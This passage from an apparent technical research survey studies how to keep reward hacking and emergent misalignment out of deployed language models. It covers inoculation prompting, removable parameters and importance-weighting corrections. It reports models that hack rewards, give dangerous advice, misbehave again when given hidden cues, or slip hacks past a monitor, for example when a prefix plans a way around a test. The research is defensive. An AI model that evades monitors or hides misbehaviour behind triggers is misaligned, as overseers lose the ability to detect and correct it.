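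The proposed explanation is that a model that already misbehaves when told to has little left to learn from examples of misbehaviour. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better, although the correlation was noisy. The explanation fits the earlier calculation for supervised training, in which inoculation makes each update smaller but never zero. These remaining updates may explain why more passes through the data sometimes weakened the protection. In some cases the trained models also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

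Researchers have also done the opposite, sampling under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then training as if the prompt had been permissive, so that the model learns to behave well even when its instructions allow misbehaviour. With removable parameters, the equivalent would be to sample from the deployed subnetwork and compute the loss with the full model. GRAFT doesn't do this, and no published experiment appears to have tried it.

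### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which rollouts the model samples. Riché and colleagues note that it can shift exploration towards the unwanted strategies, as a removable part can.

In the largest test, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the company's production training environments in November 2025. They were concerned with emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow misbehaviour, such as cheating on code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started to use it when training Claude. These figures measure how far misbehaviour spread, not whether the models stopped hacking.

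Anthropic's researchers also tried an offline version. They took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was acceptable, and trained on the edited episodes with supervised learning. The models still became misaligned, especially in tests where they acted as agents. The successful version used the same prompt for sampling and training, but it also used reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the prompts.

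O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They used GRPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model on about 15,400 questions about money, medicine and extreme sports, and rewarded it only for dangerous advice. There was no monitor and no reward for honest answers, so any protection had to come from the difference between training and release. Without any intervention, the model gave misaligned answers almost every time, including on unrelated questions. With inoculation prompting, average misalignment was much lower once the prompt was removed, but in at least one run the misbehaviour still spread to the unprompted model.

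Their own method gives the prompt a learned meaning in place of its ordinary one. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special mode, named by a new token, in which AI systems may misbehave. The system prompt included the new token during reinforcement learning but not at test time. When the documents covered a broad mix of misbehaviour, misalignment stayed low in every run. When they covered only one kind, misalignment still spread, but more slowly.

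O'Brien and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed number of steps, but the runs began to learn the dangerous behaviour at very different times. A low score can therefore mean either that the behaviour depended on the prompt or that the model had not yet learned much of it. A low score from a deployed subnetwork would be ambiguous in the same way, so tests should measure the full model too.

### When wanted traits stay behind too

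When the same prompt is present throughout training, everything the model learns can come to depend on the prompt's wording, including traits the prompt doesn't mention. Riché and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of inoculation prompting. Some of the apparent suppression of the unwanted trait may then be a general loss of what the model learned when the prompt is absent, as with the frozen adapters. Developers can vary the wording so that no phrase is a reliable cue, but this often brings back some of the unwanted trait along with the wanted one.

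Skills learned with a training prompt can remain when the prompt is removed. O'Brien and colleagues ran a second reinforcement learning experiment in which each question also came with formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks or putting a title in angle brackets. The reward was the average of a score for dangerous advice and a score for following the rules. The model got steadily better at following the rules, and did so about as well with or without the training prompt. Under inoculation prompting, the dangerous advice mostly did not carry over to responses without the prompt.

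This is good evidence that a skill learned entirely in one configuration can survive in another, because no rollouts came from the released configuration. The Countdown-Code runs without anchor rollouts had a similar result. However, language models can largely follow formatting rules already. O'Brien and colleagues caution that in their style experiments with supervised training, post-training may only have had to select a style the model already knew. A new skill might depend more on the configuration in which the model learned it.

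### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Because all the training changes the released weights, a model can pass tests run without the prompt and still misbehave when its input resembles the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

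They then trained the model under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the persona disappeared or almost disappeared when the prompt was removed. With the prompt restored, those nine models gave the name almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back, although the results varied widely between runs.

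The method of O'Brien and colleagues had the same weakness, even though its new token had no everyday meaning. In their supervised experiments, the model gave risky advice on 21% of test questions under a neutral prompt, and on 51% when the prompt said it was in "quarantine mode" but didn't include the new token. The same cue had no effect before the model learned to give risky advice.

Harmless training data can hide misbehaviour in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Anchor rollouts could have this effect if their task looked very different from the one with the loophole, because the deployed subnetwork might learn to behave well only on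 prompts that resemble the anchors. This didn't happen in the Countdown-Code experiment, in which Ward and colleagues measured hacking on the task that contained the loophole.

### Learning from one's own answers

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a model trains on its own answers or on another model's. They prompted models to answer trivia questions wrongly but help honestly with everything else, and the models gave confident falsehoods to the trivia questions. They then trained each model on one of the two sets of answers, with the prompt in place. So that a model could learn something from its own output, they discarded answers by an arbitrary rule, such as removing any answer containing a word that starts with "a". The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the training prompt is present again.

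| Model | Trained on its own answers (%) | Trained on another model's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1 | 16.1 |

(GPT-4.1 had a shorter prompt and a different filter from the other two models, so only the comparisons within rows are fair.)

Training on a model's own answers helped two of the three models, probably because the prompt already makes a model's own false answers likely, so training on them changes little. Another model's answers remain unlikely even with the prompt, so the weights have to change to make them more likely.

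A more gradual experiment supports this. The researchers collected false answers from five models and sorted them into five levels, from most to least probable, using the probability the model being trained assigned to them. For an inoculated DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt rose from 0.2% at the first level to 8.7% at the fourth, then dipped to 7.4% at the fifth. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% at the first level to 15.8% at the fourth. Without inoculation, DeepSeek's rate was between 18% and 25% at every level.

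Filtering can also make a model's own answers less typical of it. In another test with Qwen3-32B, the rule against words starting with "a" let through only 22% of its answers, and misalignment was about 12% whichever model had written the data. A different rule let through 45%, and misalignment was 2.3% with Qwen3-32B's own data and 11.5% with GPT-4.1's. Filters that discard most of a model's output may therefore lose much of the benefit of on-policy data, although the two rules also selected different kinds of answer.

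Including reasoning traces had the opposite effect from the one in the re-contextualization experiment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from Qwen3-32B's answers, including the reasoning reduced misalignment under the training prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. The prompt was present in training, and the reasoning could include the explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. Azarbal and colleagues removed the prompt, so the reasoning about tests looked like the model's own idea. The effect of the reasoning seems to have depended on whether the instruction that led to it was kept in training.

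All of these comparisons used supervised training, and they measured misbehaviour that spreads to unrelated questions rather than a hack that survives on the training task. They support sampling and training in the same configuration, as GRAFT does on its main task, but they don't show how much this matters in reinforcement learning.

### From prompts to removable parameters

The warning about filtered data should apply most directly here. If developers trained the deployed subnetwork on honest rollouts from a hacking full model, with the removable part off, it would probably pick up some of the full model's reasoning about hacks. A better monitor of final answers would not prevent this. A simple test would be to collect the full model's honest rollouts, train the subnetwork on them, and repeat the training with the reasoning removed from the rollouts. No published experiment appears to have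 done this.

GRAFT's main-task loss avoids this direct imitation, but the kept part may still learn hack-related reasoning. An honest rollout that contains such reasoning still has a positive advantage, and it updates both parts. With both parts on, the removable part may account for some of the reasoning, just as an inoculation prompt does. How much the kept part learns is unknown, because a low hack rate after ablation doesn't show what the model considers before it answers.

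Hidden triggers may be a less serious problem for removable parameters, because a user can type something that resembles an inoculation prompt but can't restore deleted parameters that way. Riché and colleagues compared the two methods in three supervised experiments, using system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, or shared its keywords or subject. These prompts often brought back the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting. When the researchers instead trained with a frozen adapter and then deleted it, they found no new triggers. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none beyond those that already worked on the original model, though the researchers consider this result weak evidence.

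The result depended on the adapter type. Triggers reappeared in a version that also adjusted the kept adapter's strength during training, although they were weaker than those after inoculation prompting. Nobody has published a similar search on a model trained with GRAFT, whose kept part learns from unflagged hacks and could associate them with features of the task prompt.

Removable parameters can also represent behaviour that no prompt reliably brings out. In one experiment by Riché and colleagues, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to produce even under an inoculation prompt. Inoculation prompting failed to suppress the trait, but adapters trained on examples of it succeeded. If the starting model cannot yet perform a hack, a removable part that learns during training may therefore work where a prompt would not, provided the monitor flags enough examples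 to train that part.

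## Measurements of importance weighting in language-model training

The best measurements of importance weights in language models come from ordinary training, which has a small version of the mismatch between the full model and the deployed part. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts, and a separate training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so training that appears to be on-policy is slightly off-policy.

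### How the engines come to disagree

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, and the inference and training engines use different orders. The effect on most tokens is negligible. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The engines agreed closely on most of the words, but after "states" the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

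Two common ways of saving time widen the gap. Quantized sampling stores the sampler's parameters with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 16. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps using an old copy of the parameters while the trainer updates its own, so the rollouts are stale.

The gap is also wider in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this choice differed in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 maths problems. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the sampling engine than in the training engine, and 94% of tokens passed through a different expert in at least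 one layer. The KL divergence between the engines averaged 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts.

Stale parameters and numerical differences can occur together, but one extra computation separates them. Let $p_\theta$ be the trainer's current probability for a token, $q$ the sampler's, and $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the training engine computes with the sampler's parameters. Then

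$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) used this split to track both terms throughout training.

### Truncated, masked and calibrated weights

The exact weight for one token is $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability. A few very large ratios make the gradient noisy, so developers usually limit the weight in one of three ways:

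$$\begin{aligned}
\text{truncated:} \quad & \min(k,\, C) \\
\text{masked:} \quad & k \text{ if } k \le C, \text{ otherwise } 0 \\
\text{calibrated:} \quad & \min\left(k,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

A common choice for $C$ is 2. Some masks also drop ratios below a lower limit. The calibrated weight comes from Yu and colleagues, who set $\lambda$ to 2.3. Its limit depends on how confident the trainer is about the token, so it can treat equal ratios differently:

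| Trainer's and sampler's probability | Exact | Truncated | Masked | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 3% and 1% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The reason for the different treatment is clearer in terms of odds. In the first row, the odds go from 3 to 7 in the sampler to 9 to 1 in the trainer, a 21-fold change. In the second row they change only about threefold. Yu and colleagues found that the typical change in odds is nearly the same for confident and unconfident tokens, so they treat a 21-fold change as an anomaly wherever it occurs. The calibrated weight limits the change in odds to a factor of $1 + \lambda$, or 3.3. (For very confident tokens, they replace $1-p$ with 0.005, because otherwise the limit would act on rounding errors in the stored probabilities.)

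Each method adds some bias to reduce noise. Truncation gives too little influence to tokens to which the trainer assigns a much higher probability than the sampler does, and masking gives them none. Calibration shifts the bias from low-confidence tokens to high-confidence ones. Yu and colleagues measured a total bias of 0.0064 for the calibrated weight and 0.0078 for truncation. The calibrated weight added 0.0081 to the gradient's variance, compared with 0.0132 for the exact weight.

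All three methods leave weights below one unchanged, except for masks with a lower limit. Small weights cause little noise. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, tokens with ratios above one accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the weights. When Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 6.0%. This result should also matter for a removable part, where small weights reduce the influence of unflagged hacks.

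### Runs that collapse and runs that recover

To measure the harm done by the mismatch alone, Zhong and colleagues built an inference engine that computes exactly the same probabilities as the training engine. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems twice, once with this engine and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with matching engines kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

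They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, where the old probabilities in the denominator of the probability ratio can come from either the sampling engine or the training engine. When the two engines matched, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With mismatched engines, the reward depended on which probabilities the loss used. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. When they came from the sampler, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

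The second failure is more surprising because using the sampler's probabilities gives the correct weight for each token. Zhong and colleagues think that some updates exploit numerical quirks of the training engine and have no benefit once the inference engine loads the new parameters. Over the first ten steps of a run on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when the engines matched.

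GRAFT could have a larger version of this problem, and the same check would take little compute. After an update, researchers could count how many token probabilities moved in the intended direction in the full model and how many did in the deployed subnetwork.

Zhong and colleagues brought Qwen3-1.7B close to the run with matching engines by truncating the token weights and discarding any rollout on which the engines' total disagreement exceeded a threshold. They caution that developers without an exact reference run can choose such thresholds only by trial and error.

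Most corrections were less successful in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems with one update per batch. The uncorrected run collapsed around step 300. Most of the weighting methods delayed the collapse, but it was then more severe. Only truncating token weights at 2 prevented it. Switching to a 16-bit number format with finer resolution didn't help.

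Zhang and colleagues had more success with smaller updates. Around step 100, the model's answers grew within a few steps from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000. They took this surge as an early warning and began halving the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the number of steps before it. This kept the run stable even with masked weights, which had failed by themselves. Starting the halving at step 250 only delayed the collapse.

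Truncation also worked well with a quantized sampler. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with an 8-bit sampler and answers of up to 20,000 tokens. With weights truncated at 2, the run closely followed a 16-bit baseline, but without weights, accuracy was noticeably lower. The 8-bit sampler generated text 10 to 20% faster, which is why developers accept the mismatch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, runs with 8-bit and 16-bit samplers also stayed close when both used truncated weights.

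Yu and colleagues compared the methods by training three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three runs.

| Token weights | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masked, with two limits | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
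| Calibrated | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated weight has the highest average in every column, but it leads masking by less than one point, and results for the same method often varied by about that much between runs. Exact weights performed better than their noise might suggest, although they apply to single tokens and not to whole rollouts.

Masking did well in the experiments by Yu and colleagues but failed in those by Zhang and colleagues, where truncation succeeded. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Zhang and colleagues trained a dense model on long answers and checked whether training collapsed, while Yu and colleagues used easier problems and compared accuracy after training. Yu and colleagues also masked tokens with very small ratios, whereas Zhang and colleagues masked only those with large ones. Expert routing may matter too, since it causes many of the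 extreme ratios in mixture-of-experts models, and it may be better to discard a token that went through the wrong experts than to reweight it.

### Quantized and stale samplers need different corrections

Li and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles for 40 steps. They compared a sampler that used 8-bit numbers with one that kept the starting parameters throughout the run. For each method, they measured the trained model's distance from one trained on-policy, as a multiple of the typical distance between two on-policy runs.

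One of the corrections they tested, score centring, uses no weights. It restores the property that makes baselines harmless on-policy, a zero average for the gradient of the log-probability, by subtracting the sampler's average:

$$A_t\left(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right]\right).$$

The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B. On-policy training took its accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

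| Correction | Quantized: distance | Quantized: accuracy (%) | Stale: distance | Stale: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 |
| Truncated weights | 0.7 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 0.8 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 |

Score centring was enough for the quantized sampler but not for the stale one. Quantization changed log-probabilities by about 0.02 per token throughout training, so it biased every update by about the same amount, and centring removed most of that bias.

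Policy lag grows because the trainer's own updates create it. Let $\Delta_n$ be the distance that the trainer's parameters have moved from the sampler's after $n$ steps, $g_n$ the correct gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. To a first approximation, the bias left after correction is $-M\Delta_n$ for some matrix $M$, so

$$\Delta_{n+1} \approx (I - \eta M)\,\Delta_n + \eta\,g_n.$$

The bias increases the lag in any direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, and the larger lag increases the next bias. Tokens with below-average advantages produce such directions under score centring. Importance weights remove this part of the bias only while the ratios stay moderate.

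On Qwen3-1.7B, the token ratios soon stopped being moderate. At step 11, their effective sample size fell below half of the batch, and the model trained with truncated weights began to move away from the on-policy runs. Its distance from those runs was 24 times the normal variation by step 20 and 152 times by step 30, and its final accuracy was 0.5%. Li and colleagues note that other researchers also saw effective sample size fall before divergence when whole rollouts were weighted.

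If the log-ratios had been normally distributed, as in the earlier formula for long rollouts, the effective sample size would have stayed above half until step 14. It fell below half sooner because a few tokens had extreme ratios. Developers should therefore measure the effective sample size directly instead of estimating it from the average disagreement.

Li and colleagues propose handling the lag with weights and the numerical discrepancy with centring. Their method also copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size drops below half. Each run on Qwen3-1.7B needed only one copy in 40 steps, and average accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training.

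Without the copies, two of the three runs ended below their starting accuracy. On text from the stale sampler, the trained models still looked close to the on-policy ones, so the usual warning sign was missing. But the trained models had begun to favour tokens that the stale sampler almost never wrote, and nothing in the training data could correct this. A deployed subnetwork could deteriorate in the same way on text that the full model never produces. Developers would notice only by sampling from the subnetwork itself, as anchor rollouts do.

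Copying the parameters has no useful equivalent in GRAFT, because it would mean sampling without the removable part.

### Where the results conflict

Li and colleagues found that PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipped ratio, failed completely with a stale sampler. They report that Marek and Ryabinin (2026) had found PPO to work with stale samplers but not with quantized ones. Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to their own version of PPO, which compared the trainer with its state just before each batch. That ratio starts at 1 however stale the sampler is, so clipping can't limit the lag. A ratio that compares the trainer with the sampler's parameters includes the lag. GRAFT's ratio omits the effect of the removable part in the same way that Li and colleagues' ratio omits the lag.

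Findings also differ on whether numerical discrepancies grow during training. Li and colleagues found that they stayed constant, but Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch increase as training became unstable, and a lower learning rate suppressed it. Li and colleagues ran only 40 steps and allowed at most 377 tokens per answer. Zhang and colleagues trained for hundreds of steps, and their measure adds up the disagreement over a whole answer, so it rises as answers get longer. Qiu and colleagues found that the mismatch stayed stable in Qwen3-8B-Base but increased in the mixture-of-experts model, even with a 16-bit sampler. Results from short runs on small models may therefore understate the mismatch.

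### Making both engines run the same subnetwork

Weights correct for a mismatch after it has occurred. For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues remove much of it at the source. Their method, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the sampler chose for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. If $I_i$ is 1 for each expert that the sampler chose and 0 for the others, and $s_i$ is the trainer's own score for expert $i$, then that expert's share of the layer's output is

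$$g_i = \frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}.$$

The selection of experts is fixed, but each expert's share still depends on the trainer's scores, so the router can keep learning. Experts that were not used to produce a token get no gradient from it.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075 per token, close to the figure for Qwen3-8B. Tokens to which the engines assigned very different probabilities became a tenth as common, and training was only 3.45% slower. In one configuration, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120. Ma and colleagues report that replay prevented such collapses and gave better results than truncated importance weights.

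The idea goes back at least to Hausknecht and Wagener's work on dropout, which saved the random subset of neurons used during sampling and reused it in the update. With half of the neurons off, PPO on a simulated running robot reached 55% of its normal score when it reused the subset and 7% when it drew a new one for the update. The benefit was less consistent on Atari games. In Breakout, with the same amount of dropout, reusing the subset gave 28% of the normal score and drawing a new one gave 53%.

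Larger networks were more sensitive to the mismatch. In a small transformer with continuous actions, switching off 10% of neurons changed the outputs about as much as switching off 75% did in a simpler network. Hausknecht and Wagener also derived a correct gradient that averages over many possible subsets, but it requires several passes through the network for each update.

Replay suits mixture-of-experts models because their routers will go on choosing experts after release, whereas GRAFT releases a single fixed subnetwork.

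### Mixing in another model's rollouts

Researchers who train reasoning models deliberately use rollouts from other models, because a weak model may never solve a hard problem by itself. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) introduced LUFFY, which puts one correct solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, into each group with seven of the learner's own attempts. LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation, so each advantage is the reward minus the group average. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the teacher's solution has an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt has −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero, and the learner is no longer trained to copy the teacher's solution.

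A proper importance weight would divide the learner's probability for each token by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, because the two models split text into tokens differently and existing collections of solutions often come without probabilities. The weight is then simply the learner's own probability $\pi$, so tokens that the learner finds unlikely have almost no effect. With this weight, the learner's outputs quickly became less varied. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the ratio $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi + 0.1)$, which changes the weight on each token's gradient to

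$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi + 0.1)^2}.$$

LUFFY gives a token with a probability of 1% a weight of 0.083 instead of 0.01, nearly as much as the 0.09 it gives a token with a probability of 90%. It scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier methods across six maths benchmarks, and it could train Llama-3.1-8B on problems too hard for on-policy learning.

The same recipe looks risky when the full model is the teacher and the deployed subnetwork is the learner. An unflagged hack would count as a correct solution and get its largest advantage on problems that the subnetwork could not solve honestly. The adjusted weights would also reinforce the tokens that the subnetwork was least likely to write, including those that begin a hack.

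In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) use other models' solutions without training the learner to copy them. Their method, PrefixRL, gives the learner the beginning of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. The gradient covers only the learner's continuation, so training is on-policy from that point and needs no importance weights. They selected 1,000 maths problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut every solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on these beginnings together with the original problems.

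With the same amount of computation, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, imitating the solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL also did better than LUFFY and importance weighting on new problems, and its gradients were less noisy than those from importance weighting. Solutions from a different family of models worked about as well.

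Training on the prefixed problems alone also improved performance on the same problems without a prefix, which Setlur and colleagues call back-generalization. This improvement was slower when the model trained only on problems with very long prefixes, but it was still measurable after 800 steps.

### Could a prefix carry a hack?

In principle, developers could use PrefixRL to give the deployed subnetwork practice on hard tasks. The full model would start a rollout, and the subnetwork would finish it with the removable part turned off. The subnetwork would never learn to write the full model's text directly. No one appears to have tested whether the subnetwork could still pick up a hack from the prefix.

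Where the prefix ends would probably matter. If the full model has already replaced the test on a Countdown puzzle and the subnetwork doesn't undo the change, every continuation earns the full reward, all advantages are zero and the subnetwork learns nothing. A prefix that contains only a plan to get around the test may be more dangerous. Suppose that five of eight continuations carry out the plan in a way the monitor misses, while the other three attempt the puzzle honestly and one of them solves it. The average reward is 0.75, so each hack and the honest solution have an advantage of +0.25, and each failure has −0.75. On balance, the update favours carrying out the plan, and all of it goes to the kept part. Back-generalization could then spread the hack to prompts without a prefix.

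Setlur and colleagues found that a learner can abandon the approach taken in its prefix. On one problem, about 90% of continuations mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem at first, but this share fell steadily while another approach's share grew from under 2%. The same changes appeared in answers without a prefix. A learner may not abandon a hack in this way, however, because a hack that the monitor misses may earn reward more reliably than honest work.

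Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding prefixes doesn't change which policies are best, provided that the prefixes come from correct solutions. With a flawed reward, "correct" only means that the solution passed the test, so the proof doesn't rule out hacks.

Researchers could first run an experiment without any training. They could take prefixes from the full model's honest rollouts, flagged hacks and unflagged hacks, let the deployed subnetwork finish them, and count how often it hacks. They could then train on each kind of prefix separately and test the subnetwork on prompts without prefixes. Even the honest prefixes would need testing, because training on honest solutions increased hacking in the re-contextualization experiment.

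### Small accidents and deliberate differences

The disagreement between two engines is mostly an accident, spread thinly over many tokens. For Qwen3-8B it adds up to a KL divergence of about 0.6 over 1,000 tokens. The final hack rates in the Countdown-Code runs, 38% for the full model and 1.6% for the deployed subnetwork, by themselves imply a divergence of at least

$$0.38\,\log\frac{0.38}{0.016} + 0.62\,\log\frac{0.62}{0.984} \approx 0.92.$$

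The total divergences are similar, but a removable part can concentrate its divergence in the few tokens that determine whether the model hacks. If a single token determined this, the divergence there would be about 1,400 times the average per-token divergence between the engines. The divergence caused by the removable part is also an intended result of training, and it grows as training continues.

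Corrections designed for accidents can therefore do the wrong thing here. In the earlier four-outcome example, suppose again that the first token settles the outcome. After the developers drop the flagged hacks, the methods give that token the following weights:

| Outcome | Exact | Truncated | Masked | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Failure | 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
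| Unflagged hack | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Truncation and calibration still favour honest solutions. Masking with only an upper limit removes both the honest solutions and the failures, leaving only the first token of an unflagged hack to learn from. The ratio of 2.5 here means that the deployed subnetwork is more likely than the full model to produce an honest solution, whereas the same ratio between two engines usually indicates an arithmetic error.
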